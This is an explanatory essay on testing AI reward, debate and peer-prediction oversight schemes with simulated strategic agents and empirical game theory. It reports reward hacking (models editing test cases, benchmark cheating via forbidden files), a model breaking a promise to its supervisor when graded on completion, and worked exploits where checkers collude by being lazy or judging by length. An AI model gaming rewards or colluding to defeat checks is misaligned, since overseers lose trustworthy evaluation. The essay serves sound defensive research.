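# Simulating strategic agents to find exploits in AI reward, debate and oversight schemes

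## What is tested, and what counts as finding an exploit

A scheme is a set of rules that turns participants' actions into outcomes and rewards. Economists call it a mechanism, and their usual examples are auctions and the clearinghouses that match young doctors to hospitals. AI developers also write schemes, some to determine which model outputs training reinforces and others to determine how a person or a weaker model checks a stronger model's work. For more than twenty years, economists and computer scientists have studied market rules by simulating traders who try to profit under them. Developers can likewise test a reward or oversight scheme with simulated agents before using it on a real system. The tests look for exploits, which are strategies that earn an agent high rewards under the rules while defeating the scheme's purpose.

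Exploits can be very simple. *The Economist as Engineer* (Roth, 2002) describes an Australian sealed-bid sale of two satellite-television licences. The highest bid won, and if the winner withdrew it, the next highest took its place. A newcomer to the industry submitted the highest bid, the next highest, and the next, then withdrew them one at a time from the top. It bought both licences for far less than it had first offered, without breaking the rules. When the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote rules for its own spectrum auctions, it required upfront deposits and made any winner who withdrew liable for the difference between the withdrawn bid and the eventual price.

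### Why a scheme is a game

In economics, a game is a situation in which what one participant gets depends partly on what the others do. Rules create a game once the participants want something. The survey *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) therefore points out that a designer who sets rules is in effect specifying a game, and has to work out how participants will play it before judging whether the rules are good.

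An AI system may not want anything, but testing a scheme doesn't require it to. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards whatever behaviour scored well, so a trained model can act like a player of its reward scheme whether or not it represents the reward.

Some models seem to adjust their behavior to what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The first copy was trained on invented documents describing an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task, and the second on invented documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. Both were then given a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an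 earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader apparently grew with training.

### Rewards, debates and paid checkers

The most common AI scheme is the reward used in training. A developer gives the model tasks, scores its outputs, and trains it towards higher scores. The score may come from an automatic check, such as running tests on a program the model wrote, or from a reward model, a second model trained to score outputs in place of a human judge. The familiar exploit is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions slightly misconfigured coding environments in which models edit the test cases so that they always pass.

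Debate is for work that is too complex for a judge to check in full. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a weaker judge (a person or a smaller model) decides who won, and the verdict sets the reward. In the protocol that Li and colleagues analyse, one debater, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check directly.

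Suppose the claim is that most papers in a field support some statistical assumption, and Alice asserts that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers (two thirds minus a half). Bob can pick a paper at random from her two thirds and has at least a one in four chance of catching a falsehood, and the judge only has to examine that one paper. Theorists worry about the obfuscated argument, a dishonest case that takes little effort to produce but that the opponent cannot refute in a reasonable time.

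A developer can also reward AI checkers for reviewing another model's work, but it is hard to decide how to reward them when nobody knows the right answer. Peer prediction, an idea from economics, sets each checker's reward by comparing its reports with those of the other checkers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to evaluating and training language models. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use it in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* with a panel of models that judges another model's answers.

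In the simplest version, two checkers separately read a model's answer to a question, and each labels it "fine" or "faulty". Each checker gets a reward of 1 if the labels agree and 0 if they differ. No one compares the labels with the truth. The designers are relying on the truth being the easiest thing for the checkers to agree on.

Economists call this rule output agreement. According to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025), honest labelling can sustain itself roughly when a checker that finds a fault has reason to expect the other to find it too, and likewise when it finds none. But the checkers can also give every answer the same label and receive the full reward each time. Chen and colleagues address this with a more complex reward, calculated over a batch of answers, which gives nothing to a checker that uses the same label throughout.

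### Strategy, payoff, regret

A strategy is a rule for what a participant does in every situation it may meet. A checker's strategy could be "report what I found", "always say fine", or "say fine unless the answer is very long". A strategy's payoff is what the participant gains from it on average, given what the others play. For example, honest labelling may have a high payoff when the partner is also honest, and a much lower one when the partner calls everything faulty.

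A participant's best response is the strategy with the highest payoff against the others' strategies. Against a partner that always says "fine", the best response is to always say "fine" too, however bad the answers are. Regret is the most a participant could gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. An honest checker with that partner has some regret, because it loses its reward on every answer it labels faulty. When no participant has any regret, the combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one can gain by changing only their own strategy.

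Two checkers that say "fine" to everything can be in a Nash equilibrium, even though the scheme is then useless. An equilibrium is a prediction about which behaviour will last, and that behaviour may not be what the designers wanted. To find an exploit, the designers therefore have to measure whether the scheme achieves its purpose, in this case by counting how many faulty answers get through, as well as the payoffs that the simulator produces automatically. A high payoff alone does not prove there is an exploit, because a debater can also get one by finding real errors, as the designers intended.

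### How a test runs

Wellman and colleagues call the general method empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA). Applied to a scheme, it goes roughly as follows.

1. Write the rules as a simulator, a program that takes the participants' actions and returns outcomes and rewards. For the two checkers this means a supply of answers with known faults, some account of how often a checker notices a fault, and the payment rule.
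2. Choose the participants and an initial set of strategies. These can be hand-written rules, programs trained by reinforcement learning, or language models with instructions.
3. Run the combinations of strategies many times, since luck affects any single run.
4. Average the results into a table of estimated payoffs, which is the empirical game.
5. Find the equilibria of that table, then search outside it for a strategy that would earn more against them. Add whatever turns up and return to the third step.
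6. Look at what the strategies that survive do to the purpose of the scheme.
7. Change the rules and start again, because participants will adapt to the new rules as well.

Wellman and colleagues warn that the simulator only approximates the real situation, that the table normally covers a small part of the possible strategies, and that its payoffs are estimated from noisy data. Repairs also vary in how well they work. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a loop in which a "hacker" attacks the automatic graders of coding benchmarks and a "fixer" repairs them. On one benchmark, this cut the success rate of a held-out set of publicly reported exploits from 62% to 0%. On another, the success rate of previously documented exploits fell only from 50% to 39%.

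### The alternatives

A mathematical proof covers every possible strategy, including those nobody has thought of, but only within its assumptions. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best policy for each debater whatever the other does, provided that the claim can be broken into parts and small errors in any part would not change the answer. A proof also doesn't guarantee that participants will play the optimal strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) put two language models through the same auction, in which honest bidding is provably best. One model followed that strategy almost perfectly, while the other barely followed it at all.

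Laboratory experiments test the rules on real people. Economists ran them while the FCC was still writing its auction rules, as Plott (1997) describes in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*. Researchers now run them on debate with human judges, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that these judges respond differently from weaker AI judges.

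A small live trial needs no model of the participants. Duflo (2017) argues in *The Economist as Plumber* that some tinkering in the real world is unavoidable because theory gives so little guidance on which details will matter. The American clearinghouse for young doctors replaced an early matching algorithm after a brief trial because, according to Roth, the algorithm had unacceptable incentive properties. The drawback of live trials is that mistakes affect real people.

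### What "reliable" would mean

A miss is an exploit that the test fails to find, and a false alarm is one that it reports but real participants do not use. Wellman and colleagues measure these errors for equilibria using two measures from information retrieval. Recall is the share of true equilibria that the simulated game reproduces, and precision is the share of reported equilibria that are true. Both measures also work for exploits.

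Whether a simulated exploit is a false alarm depends on who will take part in the real scheme. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules that assign applicants to places according to their stated preferences. Language-model agents were less truthful under one of these rules than under the standard rule, even though people often feel safe stating their true preferences under it. Anyone using those agents to simulate a market for humans would probably overestimate how much participants would misstate their preferences, but in a market for language models the problem would be real.

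Some tests are inconclusive because the agents were too weak to exploit anything or were not trying. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with OpenTrust, a protocol that deliberately provides no oversight, since the judge believes whatever the AI system says. On a sample of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge under OpenTrust would therefore look very accurate, but the result would not show how the protocol would perform with a dishonest system.

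A useful test should also rank exploits correctly by severity, since designers rarely have time to fix everything. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of searching for loopholes in simulated versions of real regulations, with a language model rating each loophole from 1 to 4. Evolutionary search produced the most severe loopholes, averaging 2.9 against 1.9 for reinforcement learning. But they were rated much less feasible (1.9 against 2.8), probably because they relied on invented institutional details. A designer who started with the most severe loopholes would therefore have worked on the least plausible ones first.

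Timing also matters. Roth notes that in three large market designs of the 1990s, only about a year passed between commission and delivery. A test fails if it finds an exploit only after the rules are final, though the exploit may still be instructive.

### Counting misses

Misses are the hardest of these to count, because nobody has the full list of exploits. A miss becomes known only if someone later uses the exploit and someone else notices. Years without an incident might mean that the scheme is sound, that nobody has tried hard to exploit it, or that the exploit leaves no trace.

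The best remedy so far is to plant weaknesses and see how many the test finds. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench*, for audits of models rather than schemes. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator try to identify each model's behaviour. With ordinary chat access and ten guesses per attempt, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised that to 58%.

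Liu and colleagues come closest to directly measuring how many of a scheme's loopholes a simulated agent finds. They built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they took a real regulation and removed the amendments that had closed its known loopholes. In the other 40 they planted their own loopholes, half of them in fictional worlds. They then trained a language model to score well under the rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. It rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes and found 52% of those planted in realistic settings. On the historical rules, 91% of the strategies it found matched a known loophole.

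The remaining 9% are not all false alarms. Under the simulated drug-patent rules, the run also found loopholes that no law yet closes, though bills before the US Congress would. A planted test can likewise miss real exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) places forbidden files in 89 coding tasks and logs every access to them. Every flag marks real cheating, but an agent that cheats in another way is counted as honest, so the measured rate of cheating is a lower bound.

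Planted weaknesses also differ from natural ones. In *AuditBench*, the best tool found more than 80% of behaviours that the researchers had instilled through documents describing them, but it gave little or no advantage when they had used demonstrations followed by the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. Historical loopholes have a different bias, because regulators have already noticed them and a language model may well have read about them. Liu and colleagues recovered 54% of them by sampling repeatedly from the model with no further training. The 61% therefore probably overestimates what the same search would find in a scheme that nobody has written about yet.

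## From simulation runs to a payoff table

Wellman and colleagues trace the first published payoff table of this kind to William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, which studied an auction that determines which firms join a supply chain. Walsh simulated a family of bidding rules against each other, estimated what each one earned and looked for equilibria among them. In 2002 he and a group at IBM applied the same approach to pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, and argued for it as a general method. The name empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) followed soon after. It is called empirical because the game exists only as a program, so the analyst has to run it to estimate the payoffs, whereas ordinary game theory deduces its results from a game written out in full.

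### The simulator and the strategies

In *Generating Trading Agent Strategies*, Reeves (2005) gives the simulator each participant's private information as well as its strategy. In an auction, this information is what the goods are worth to each bidder. For two checkers, it would be what each noticed in the answer. Reeves also inputs a number that seeds the program's random choices, so the same inputs always produce the same payoffs. An analyst can then replay a run with one strategy changed and the other inputs unchanged.

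A strategy may run to thousands of lines of code and react to a long history of events, but it takes only one row of the table. The main attraction of the method is that designers can make the simulated world as complicated as they like and still have only a small game to solve.

The usual way to choose strategies is to start with a simple rule and add an adjustable number. Wellman and colleagues give the example of three bidders in a series of three auctions, where each bids a fixed fraction of the value the next item would add to the items it has already won. The fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give three strategies. The starting rule doesn't have to be good. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid, bidding the full value guarantees zero profit, but bidding some fractions of the value does much better.

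Reeves tested the method on a game whose equilibrium is known from theory. With four bidders in such a sealed-bid auction, and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equilibrium is for everyone to bid three quarters of their value. He let bidders choose from 41 fractions of their value, between 0 and 1, which made 135,751 distinct combinations, and simulated each one 15,000 times. The estimates converged on the known equilibrium, but this took about two billion simulated auctions for one of the simplest games in the literature.

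### Counting combinations and computing regret

With n participants and k strategies, there are kⁿ ways to assign strategies to participants. But many schemes are symmetric, which means that the participants are interchangeable and a strategy's payoff depends only on how many of the others play each strategy. The payoff table then needs only one row for each set of counts, which reduces the number of rows to C(n+k−1, n), the number of ways to choose n things from n+k−1. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of six players and three strategies, which need 28 rows instead of 729. The IBM group's largest games, with twenty agents and three strategies, need 231 rows instead of about 3.5 billion.

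Symmetry reduces the number of strategy combinations, but ten participants with the same ten strategies still produce 92,378. A debate in which one side breaks up claims and the other picks which part to dispute isn't symmetric, so five strategies for each side mean 25 separate cells.

Once the table has payoffs in it, the analyst looks for combinations with low regret. For participant i in a combination s, the formula is:

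regretᵢ(s) = max over t of uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the participant's own strategy, s₋ᵢ is everyone else's strategies, uᵢ is the participant's average payoff, and t ranges over the strategies the participant could switch to. The regret of the whole combination is the largest regret among its participants.

In the three-bidder example, Wellman and colleagues simulated each of the ten distinct combinations 10,000 times. When everyone bids 30% of the value, each bidder earns 51.5 on average. A bidder that raises its fraction to 50% while the others stay at 30% earns 44.2, and one that raises it to 70% earns 28.9. No bidder gains by switching alone, so everyone bidding 30% is an equilibrium, and it is the only one in the table.

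Checking that result required simulating three of the ten combinations, the one being checked and the two reached when one agent switches strategy. Finding an equilibrium usually requires more combinations, but often far fewer than the full table. Analysts therefore simulate in rounds. They solve the part of the table they have, simulate the switches that could overturn the solution, and solve again.

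Researchers can also refine the table by adding strategies. Wellman and colleagues simulated a bidder that bids 40% against two that bid 30%. It earned 50.48, less than it would have earned by bidding 30%, so the equilibrium held. Predicting a new cell from its neighbours takes less computation than simulating it. Averaging the payoffs for 30% and 50% would have given 47.85, which leads to the same conclusion here, but the error of 2.63 is more than twice the difference between the simulated payoffs for 30% and 40%.

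### Two checkers, two strategies

The two-checker scheme is small enough to work through by hand, using illustrative numbers. Suppose 70% of the answers are fine. An honest checker labels an answer correctly 90% of the time, and the two checkers make their mistakes independently. The effort of checking honestly reduces a checker's payoff by 0.2. A lazy checker labels everything "fine" without any effort. Each checker still earns 1 when their labels match.

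Two honest checkers agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so each earns 0.82 − 0.2 = 0.62. An honest checker calls 90% of the fine answers and 10% of the faulty ones fine, which is 66% of all answers. It therefore agrees with a lazy partner 66% of the time, so the lazy checker earns 0.66 and the honest one earns 0.66 − 0.2 = 0.46. Two lazy checkers always agree and earn 1 each.

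A checker gains 0.04 by being lazy if its partner is honest and 0.54 if its partner is lazy. Laziness has the higher payoff in both cases, so the only equilibrium is for both checkers to be lazy. If the scheme rejects an answer when either checker objects, two honest checkers let through 1% of the faulty answers and two lazy ones let through all of them, which makes laziness an exploit.

An obvious fix is a spot check, in which an expert examines a random 25% of the answers and each checker earns an extra 1 for every correct label among them. The bonus adds 0.225 to an honest checker's average payoff and 0.175 to a lazy one's.

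| Checker | Partner | Payoff without spot check | Payoff with spot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.62 | 0.845 |
| Lazy | Honest | 0.66 | 0.835 |
| Honest | Lazy | 0.46 | 0.685 |
| Lazy | Lazy | 1.00 | 1.175 |

The honest pair is now an equilibrium, because a checker that turns lazy sees its payoff drop from 0.845 to 0.835. Any spot-check rate above 20% would make it one. But the lazy pair is still an equilibrium too, with much higher payoffs. Designers who asked only whether honesty is an equilibrium would approve the repaired scheme.

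### Which equilibrium to expect

Regret can't settle which of the two equilibria will come about, since it is zero at both. A common tool for this is replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology. Imagine a large population of checkers that meet in random pairs. Each strategy's share of the population grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the average:

rate of change of share = share × (the strategy's payoff − the average payoff)

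Let x be the share of checkers who are honest. With the spot check in place, an honest checker earns 0.845x + 0.685(1 − x) on average, and a lazy one earns 0.835x + 1.175(1 − x). Honest checkers earn more only when x is above 0.98. If 99% of checkers start out honest, honest checkers earn 0.005 more than lazy ones and slowly take over. If 97% do, they earn 0.005 less, and the population shifts, slowly at first, towards all checkers being lazy. The repair therefore works only if more than 98% of checkers start out honest, so it probably wouldn't work in practice.

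Designers can use the same arithmetic to compare repairs. Spot-checking every answer would lower the threshold only to 68%, and anyone who could do that would have little need for the scheme. Keeping the spot-check rate at 25% and raising the reward for a correct label from 1 to 5.8 would lower the threshold to 50%.

Wellman and colleagues note that some standard reinforcement-learning algorithms are formally related to replicator dynamics, so the biological story can also be read as one about AI training. In that reading, x is the probability that a learning checker labels honestly, and the starting point is its behaviour when training begins. The relation concerns simple algorithms, so for language models the threshold is at most a rough warning. Copies of one model might also all switch to laziness at once rather than gradually.

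Analysts also use replicator dynamics to find equilibria, by starting from many different mixtures and seeing where each one settles, though some never do. Tuyls and colleagues found a cycle among Go programs that a single strength rating for each program cannot show. One early version of AlphaGo beat a second, the second beat the older program Zen, and Zen beat the first.

### How many runs are enough

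A simulator estimates these payoffs by averaging noisy runs. In the checker example, a run is one answer that both checkers label, and the labels either match or don't. Without the spot check, the variance of a single run is 0.82 × 0.18 ≈ 0.148 for the honest pair and 0.66 × 0.34 ≈ 0.224 for a lazy checker with an honest partner. With n runs per cell, the difference between the two averages has a standard error, or typical error, of √((0.148 + 0.224)/n). At about 930 runs per cell, the standard error is 0.02, so the true gain of 0.04 is two standard errors from zero. With only 100 runs per cell, honest checking would have the higher average payoff in about one test in four, and the test would miss the exploit.

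Repairing a scheme can increase the number of runs needed. After the spot check is added, honesty leads by only 0.01 and the payoffs are noisier, so the same standard of evidence takes about 32,000 runs per cell. A designer who adjusts a scheme until honesty only just beats cheating will generally need the most simulation, because the gap between their payoffs is then so small.

Real studies can take far more computation. Reeves reports an auction payoff table for five players and three strategies, which has 21 combinations. Filling it took weeks of processor time and more than 45 million simulated games for each combination.

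Some of the noise is avoidable. A lazy checker scores well when a batch happens to contain unusually many fine answers. Since the designers know that 70% of answers are fine overall, they can correct its average score for this luck. This correction, called the method of control variates, cuts the 930 runs in the checker example to about 600. Wellman and colleagues describe a study of a simulated supply chain where each run took seven processor-hours. Correcting for the level of consumer demand reduced the simulation needed by up to half.

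With too few runs, the estimated table can also have equilibria that the true game lacks. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games and estimated a table for each. With 100 runs per combination, many combinations appeared to be approximate equilibria but were not equilibria of the true games. The number of these false equilibria fell steadily as they increased the runs to 1,000.

Bounding the error in the payoffs gives a guarantee against this. If every payoff in the table is within e of its true value, every regret is within 2e of its true value, because regret is the difference between two payoffs and at worst the two err in opposite directions. Tuyls and colleagues prove that in an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, no player could gain more than 2e by switching strategies in the true game. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2019) also show, in *Learning Equilibria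 of Simulation-Based Games*, that with high probability every equilibrium of the true game is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated one, so sampling error alone need not hide any. These guarantees apply only to the strategies in the table.

The guarantees require many runs. The simplest version assumes only the range of the payoffs. For the original checker scheme, it would take about 6,300 runs per cell to be 95% sure that all four estimated payoffs are within 0.02 of their true values and every regret within 0.04. Tuyls and colleagues applied a bound of this kind to three versions of AlphaGo, with between 63 and 133 recorded games for each pair. Although one version clearly beat the other two, the bound could only establish, with a probability of at least 78%, that switching from it to another version would not raise the chance of winning by more than 30 percentage points.

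The estimates are usually better than the bounds suggest. In a small auction game with 20 runs per cell, Wellman and colleagues calculated that the payoff estimates could be off by as much as 5.63. They then tried the bootstrap, which resamples the recorded runs at random and recalculates the regret each time. This put the regret of the estimated equilibrium below 0.72 with 95% confidence, and the true regret was 0.01.

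### Three gaps between the table and the real scheme

More runs reduce sampling error but don't address the other two gaps that Wellman and colleagues warn of, the limited set of strategies and the simulator itself. Either can change the conclusion about the checkers. To see how the strategy set can do so, suppose a checker could, without effort, label answers correctly 75% of the time by glancing at a surface feature, such as whether an answer shows its working. With an honest partner and the spot check in place, this checker would match its partner's label 70% of the time and earn 0.70 + 0.1875 = 0.8875, more than the 0.845 for honesty, so the honest pair would no longer be an equilibrium. If both checkers glance at the same feature, they always agree and earn 1.1875 each, slightly more than two lazy checkers, while a quarter of the faulty answers get through. A table with only the "honest"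 and "lazy" strategies would miss this. Automated searches for new strategies can narrow the gap, but Wellman and colleagues concede that theory rarely connects the equilibria of a restricted game to those of the full one, so confidence has to come mostly from experience.

The simulator's assumptions matter just as much. The worked example assumes that the two checkers make independent mistakes, but copies of one model may make the same ones. In the extreme case, two honest copies always agree and earn 0.8 each without any spot check, while a copy that turned lazy would earn only 0.66. Honesty would then be an equilibrium of the original scheme, although 10% of faulty answers would get through instead of 1%. A correlation of about 0.22 between the checkers' mistakes is enough to make honesty an equilibrium. Above that level, designers who assumed independence would wrongly conclude that honest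 checkers have a reason to turn lazy, and would overestimate how many faults honest checkers catch. It would help to measure how often the checkers err together before running any simulations.

### Would participants follow a security protocol?

Wellman, Kim and Duong (2013), in *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains*, used EGTA to test introduction-based routing, a protocol meant to deter attacks on computer networks. Under this protocol, two machines can connect only if machines already connected to them introduce them. Each machine keeps reputation scores for the machines it knows about and passes on reports of misbehaviour. Earlier simulations had shown that networks resist attack well when every non-malicious machine follows the protocol. But following it means turning away some connections that might have been useful, so a machine might do better to leave enforcement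 to others.

A strategy in this study was a list of settings, such as how bad a reputation has to be before the machine refuses an introduction. The researchers classed one region of these settings as compliant and the rest as non-compliant. They started with the designers' recommended policy and an oblivious one that accepted and introduced everybody. A search program then proposed variations. To challenge the result in both directions, it looked for non-compliant strategies that would destabilize the most compliant equilibrium found so far, and for compliant strategies that would destabilize the least compliant one.

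The study tested three simulated networks of 633 to 4,956 machines, made up of clients, servers, and two layers of intermediaries that introduce them to each other. No one could solve a game with thousands of players, so each player stood for a group of machines. In the largest network, three players stood for 4,851 clients, and one player stood for each of the other types. A year of work and more than three million simulation runs covered only 36%, 2% and 23% of the possible combinations in the three networks.

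The researchers found substantial but not universal compliance, which they judged sufficient for the protocol's security goals. Machines under attack had the strongest reason to comply. In the largest network, where attackers targeted only servers, the servers complied in all eleven of the most stable equilibria. The search program had found the strategy they used, which clearly beat the one the designers recommended. In the smallest network, where attackers also targeted clients, both clients and servers complied in all thirteen reported equilibria. The intermediaries had little reason to comply or not to, and the researchers suggested giving them extra incentives.

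The finding about machines under attack is more convincing than the one about overall compliance, because the analysis barely predicts overall compliance. Across those eleven equilibria in the largest network, the share of all machines that complied ranged from 1% to 99%, depending mainly on what the clients did.

The grouping may also make the protocol look more resistant to defection than it is. When one client player switches strategy, 1,617 machines switch together, and they suffer any harm their combined defection does to the network. A machine that defected alone would barely be affected by the harm it caused, so it has more reason to free-ride than the simulation suggests. Wellman and colleagues point out in a later survey that this form of grouping does not preserve the effect of one participant switching alone, and they describe newer forms that do.

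The attackers followed fixed rules and were not players in the game, so the study could estimate whether ordinary machines would cooperate, but not whether an attacker could find a way around the protocol.

In the third network the servers did not comply, even though they were under attack. The researchers regarded this as weak evidence against their general finding. The servers' strategy was close to the somewhat arbitrary line between compliant and non-compliant, and it earned only 22 more than a compliant alternative, while servers' payoffs generally exceeded a million. The result also depended on a single client strategy, which the search program had added in its last round. Without that strategy, the servers complied in the only equilibrium, as did everyone else except one layer of intermediaries.

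## Searching for strategies nobody wrote down

A payoff table can reveal an exploit only if someone has listed it as a strategy. Suppose the designers of the two-checker scheme replace the spot check with a cheaper rule, used by Chen and colleagues, that pays nothing to a checker whose labels never vary. A lazy checker now earns 0 whatever its partner does, while an honest one earns the same as in the original scheme. In a table with only these two strategies, honesty wins outright.

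A checker using a third strategy marks the longest 30% of answers "faulty" and the rest "fine" without reading any of them. We assume that length is unrelated to faults. The checker's labels vary, so it still earns its reward, and two checkers using this strategy always agree.

| Checker | Honest partner | Lazy partner | Partner that marks the longest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.364 |
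| Lazy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marks the longest 30% | 0.564 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

An honest partner calls 66% of answers fine and 34% faulty, so its labels match the new checker's labels 56.4% of the time (0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.34). Two honest checkers are still in equilibrium, but so are two checkers that judge by length, and those two earn much more while letting through 70% of the faulty answers. Under the replicator dynamics, honesty spreads only if more than about 92% of checkers start out honest.

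The 30% figure was a guess. A checker that marks a share f of answers faulty without reading them earns 0.66 − 0.32f with an honest partner, which beats 0.62 whenever f is below 12.5%. Marking only the longest 1% of answers earns 0.657, so the honest pair isn't an equilibrium. A designer who tested only 30% would have missed the more profitable exploit at smaller shares.

### The double oracle method

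The standard way to search for missing strategies dates from 2003, when McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, studied a robot that has to cross a building without being seen. An opponent has hidden sensors along the way. If the robot knew how likely each placement was, ordinary path-planning software could quickly find the least exposed route. But nobody can list every route, and two sensors with 100 possible positions already give 4,950 placements. The method therefore builds the table gradually:

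1. Start with a few strategies for each side and fill in their payoffs.
2. Find an equilibrium of this small table. It is often a mixture. In one of the robot problems, the opponent's two favourite placements had probabilities of 42% and 28%.
3. For each side, search all possible strategies for the best response to the other side's mixture. The procedure that does this is called an oracle, and there is one for each side.
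4. If neither side can improve on what it already earns, stop. Otherwise add the new strategies and go back to the second step.

If the oracles are exact, the method stops only at an equilibrium of the full game. On the robot problems, McMahan and colleagues' algorithms were at least ten times faster than solving the whole game directly. But in the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game.

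On the repaired checker scheme, the method would start with the honest and lazy strategies and find that everyone should be honest. The oracle would then search for the best response to an honest partner and return something like "call everything fine except one answer in a hundred". If the flagged answer is always the longest, two such checkers earn 1 each and honesty drops out of the solution, so the search would have found the exploit in its first round.

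Suppose the designers respond by paying only checkers that mark about 34% of answers faulty over the long run, as honest ones do. If no feature visible at a glance reveals a fault, honesty is now the best response to an honest partner, so the search stops immediately. The honest pair is an equilibrium, but two checkers that both mark the longest 34% of answers faulty still earn 1 each. The search never finds this strategy because it only works when the partner uses it too. Wellman and colleagues note that analysts of games with several equilibria may want to find a varied set of them, and that giving the oracle a goal other than its own payoff can steer the search towards different ones.

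### Choosing the opponents to train against

Most simulated schemes have no fast algorithm for computing a best response. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, use deep reinforcement learning instead. In each round, the analyst solves the current table and chooses a mixture of opponents. A new neural network then plays many simulated games against opponents drawn from that mixture, and training shifts it towards actions that earn more reward. The analyst adds the trained network to the table as a new strategy and simulates it against the others.

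PSRO also lets the analyst choose the rule that picks the training opponents. Training against the table's equilibrium gives the double oracle method. Weighting all strategies so far equally gives fictitious play, a method from 1951, and using only the latest strategy is self-play. Lanctot and colleagues argued that training against the equilibrium alone produces strategies that are too specialised. One of their alternatives gives every strategy found so far at least a small probability. It also changes the mixture gradually, because an abrupt change could make a new network lose what the previous one had learned.

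The choice of partners can decide whether a test finds an exploit. In the checker scheme with the 34% requirement, a learner facing only honest partners does best by being honest. Against an even mix of honest and lazy partners, honesty earns 0.54, while marking 34% of answers faulty without reading them earns 0.61. The learner would then stop reading, even though no sensible checker would be lazy under these rules. The next learner would have nothing to copy if this one chose its 34% at random. But if it happened to choose them by length, the next learner could profit by copying it, and the search would move toward the hidden equilibrium.

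No one knows which rule is best for a given game, according to Wellman and colleagues. In one simple auction game, even adding random strategies sped up the search substantially. Researchers have started using language models to search for better rules. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a model rewrites PSRO's rule for picking training opponents and its rule for producing the final mixture for evaluation.

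### Progress is not guaranteed

Adding strategies can make the table's solution worse before it gets better. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player game from Jordan and colleagues (2010). Strategies 1, 2 and 3 always earn 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Strategy 4 earns 4 against strategy 1, 6 against strategy 2, 8 against strategy 3 and 4 against itself.

With only strategy 1 in the table, both players earn 1. Either could earn 4 by switching to strategy 4, so the regret in the full game is 3. Once strategy 2 is added, both players use it and earn 2, but switching to strategy 4 would now earn 6, so the regret rises to 4. Adding strategy 3 raises it to 5, and it falls to zero only when strategy 4 is added. An analyst who stopped after three rounds would have a solution with higher regret than the first one and wouldn't know it, because regret measured only against strategies in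 the table is zero at every stage.

A perfect oracle would avoid this path, since the best response to strategy 1 is strategy 4. Trained oracles are less reliable. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) notes that exact best responses are rarely practical to compute, so PSRO uses strategies that perform well instead. An oracle that accepted the first small improvement it found could easily add the strategies in the order 2, 3, 4.

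One rule is to use the mixture of known strategies with the lowest regret in the full game. That regret never rises as strategies are added, but it is hard to measure, and Wellman and colleagues report that other rules can work better.

### Double auctions

Researchers first tried automated search within EGTA on double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both make offers, as on a stock exchange. Phelps, Marcinkiewicz and Parsons (2006), in *A Novel Method for Automatic Strategy Acquisition in N-player Non-zero-sum Games*, simulated twelve traders in a version that collects all the offers and then executes every trade at a single price. They began with three known strategies: offering one's true value; Roth-Erev, a simple form of reinforcement learning; and Gjerstad-Dickhaut, which estimates from past trades how likely each offer is to succeed and picks the one with the highest expected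 profit.

Under the replicator dynamics, 94% of random starting populations ended with every trader using Gjerstad-Dickhaut. When the researchers raised Roth-Erev's payoffs by 5% and cut the other two strategies' by 2.5%, every trader ended up using Roth-Erev in 61% of starting populations. They had run each combination only 2,000 times, and concluded that small errors in the payoffs could overturn their original prediction. The same result suggested that a slightly better version of Roth-Erev might take over the market, so they used a genetic algorithm to look for one. It scored each candidate by the share of starting populations that ended up adopting it, and the evolved strategy scored well.

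Phelps and colleagues chose this design because they distrusted ordinary co-evolution, in which strategies evolve against each other without a payoff table. The population can cycle through the same strategies, since an old one may become profitable again once the strategies that beat it have disappeared. A population that has nearly settled also has little variety, so it is bad at finding a new strategy that would destabilize it.

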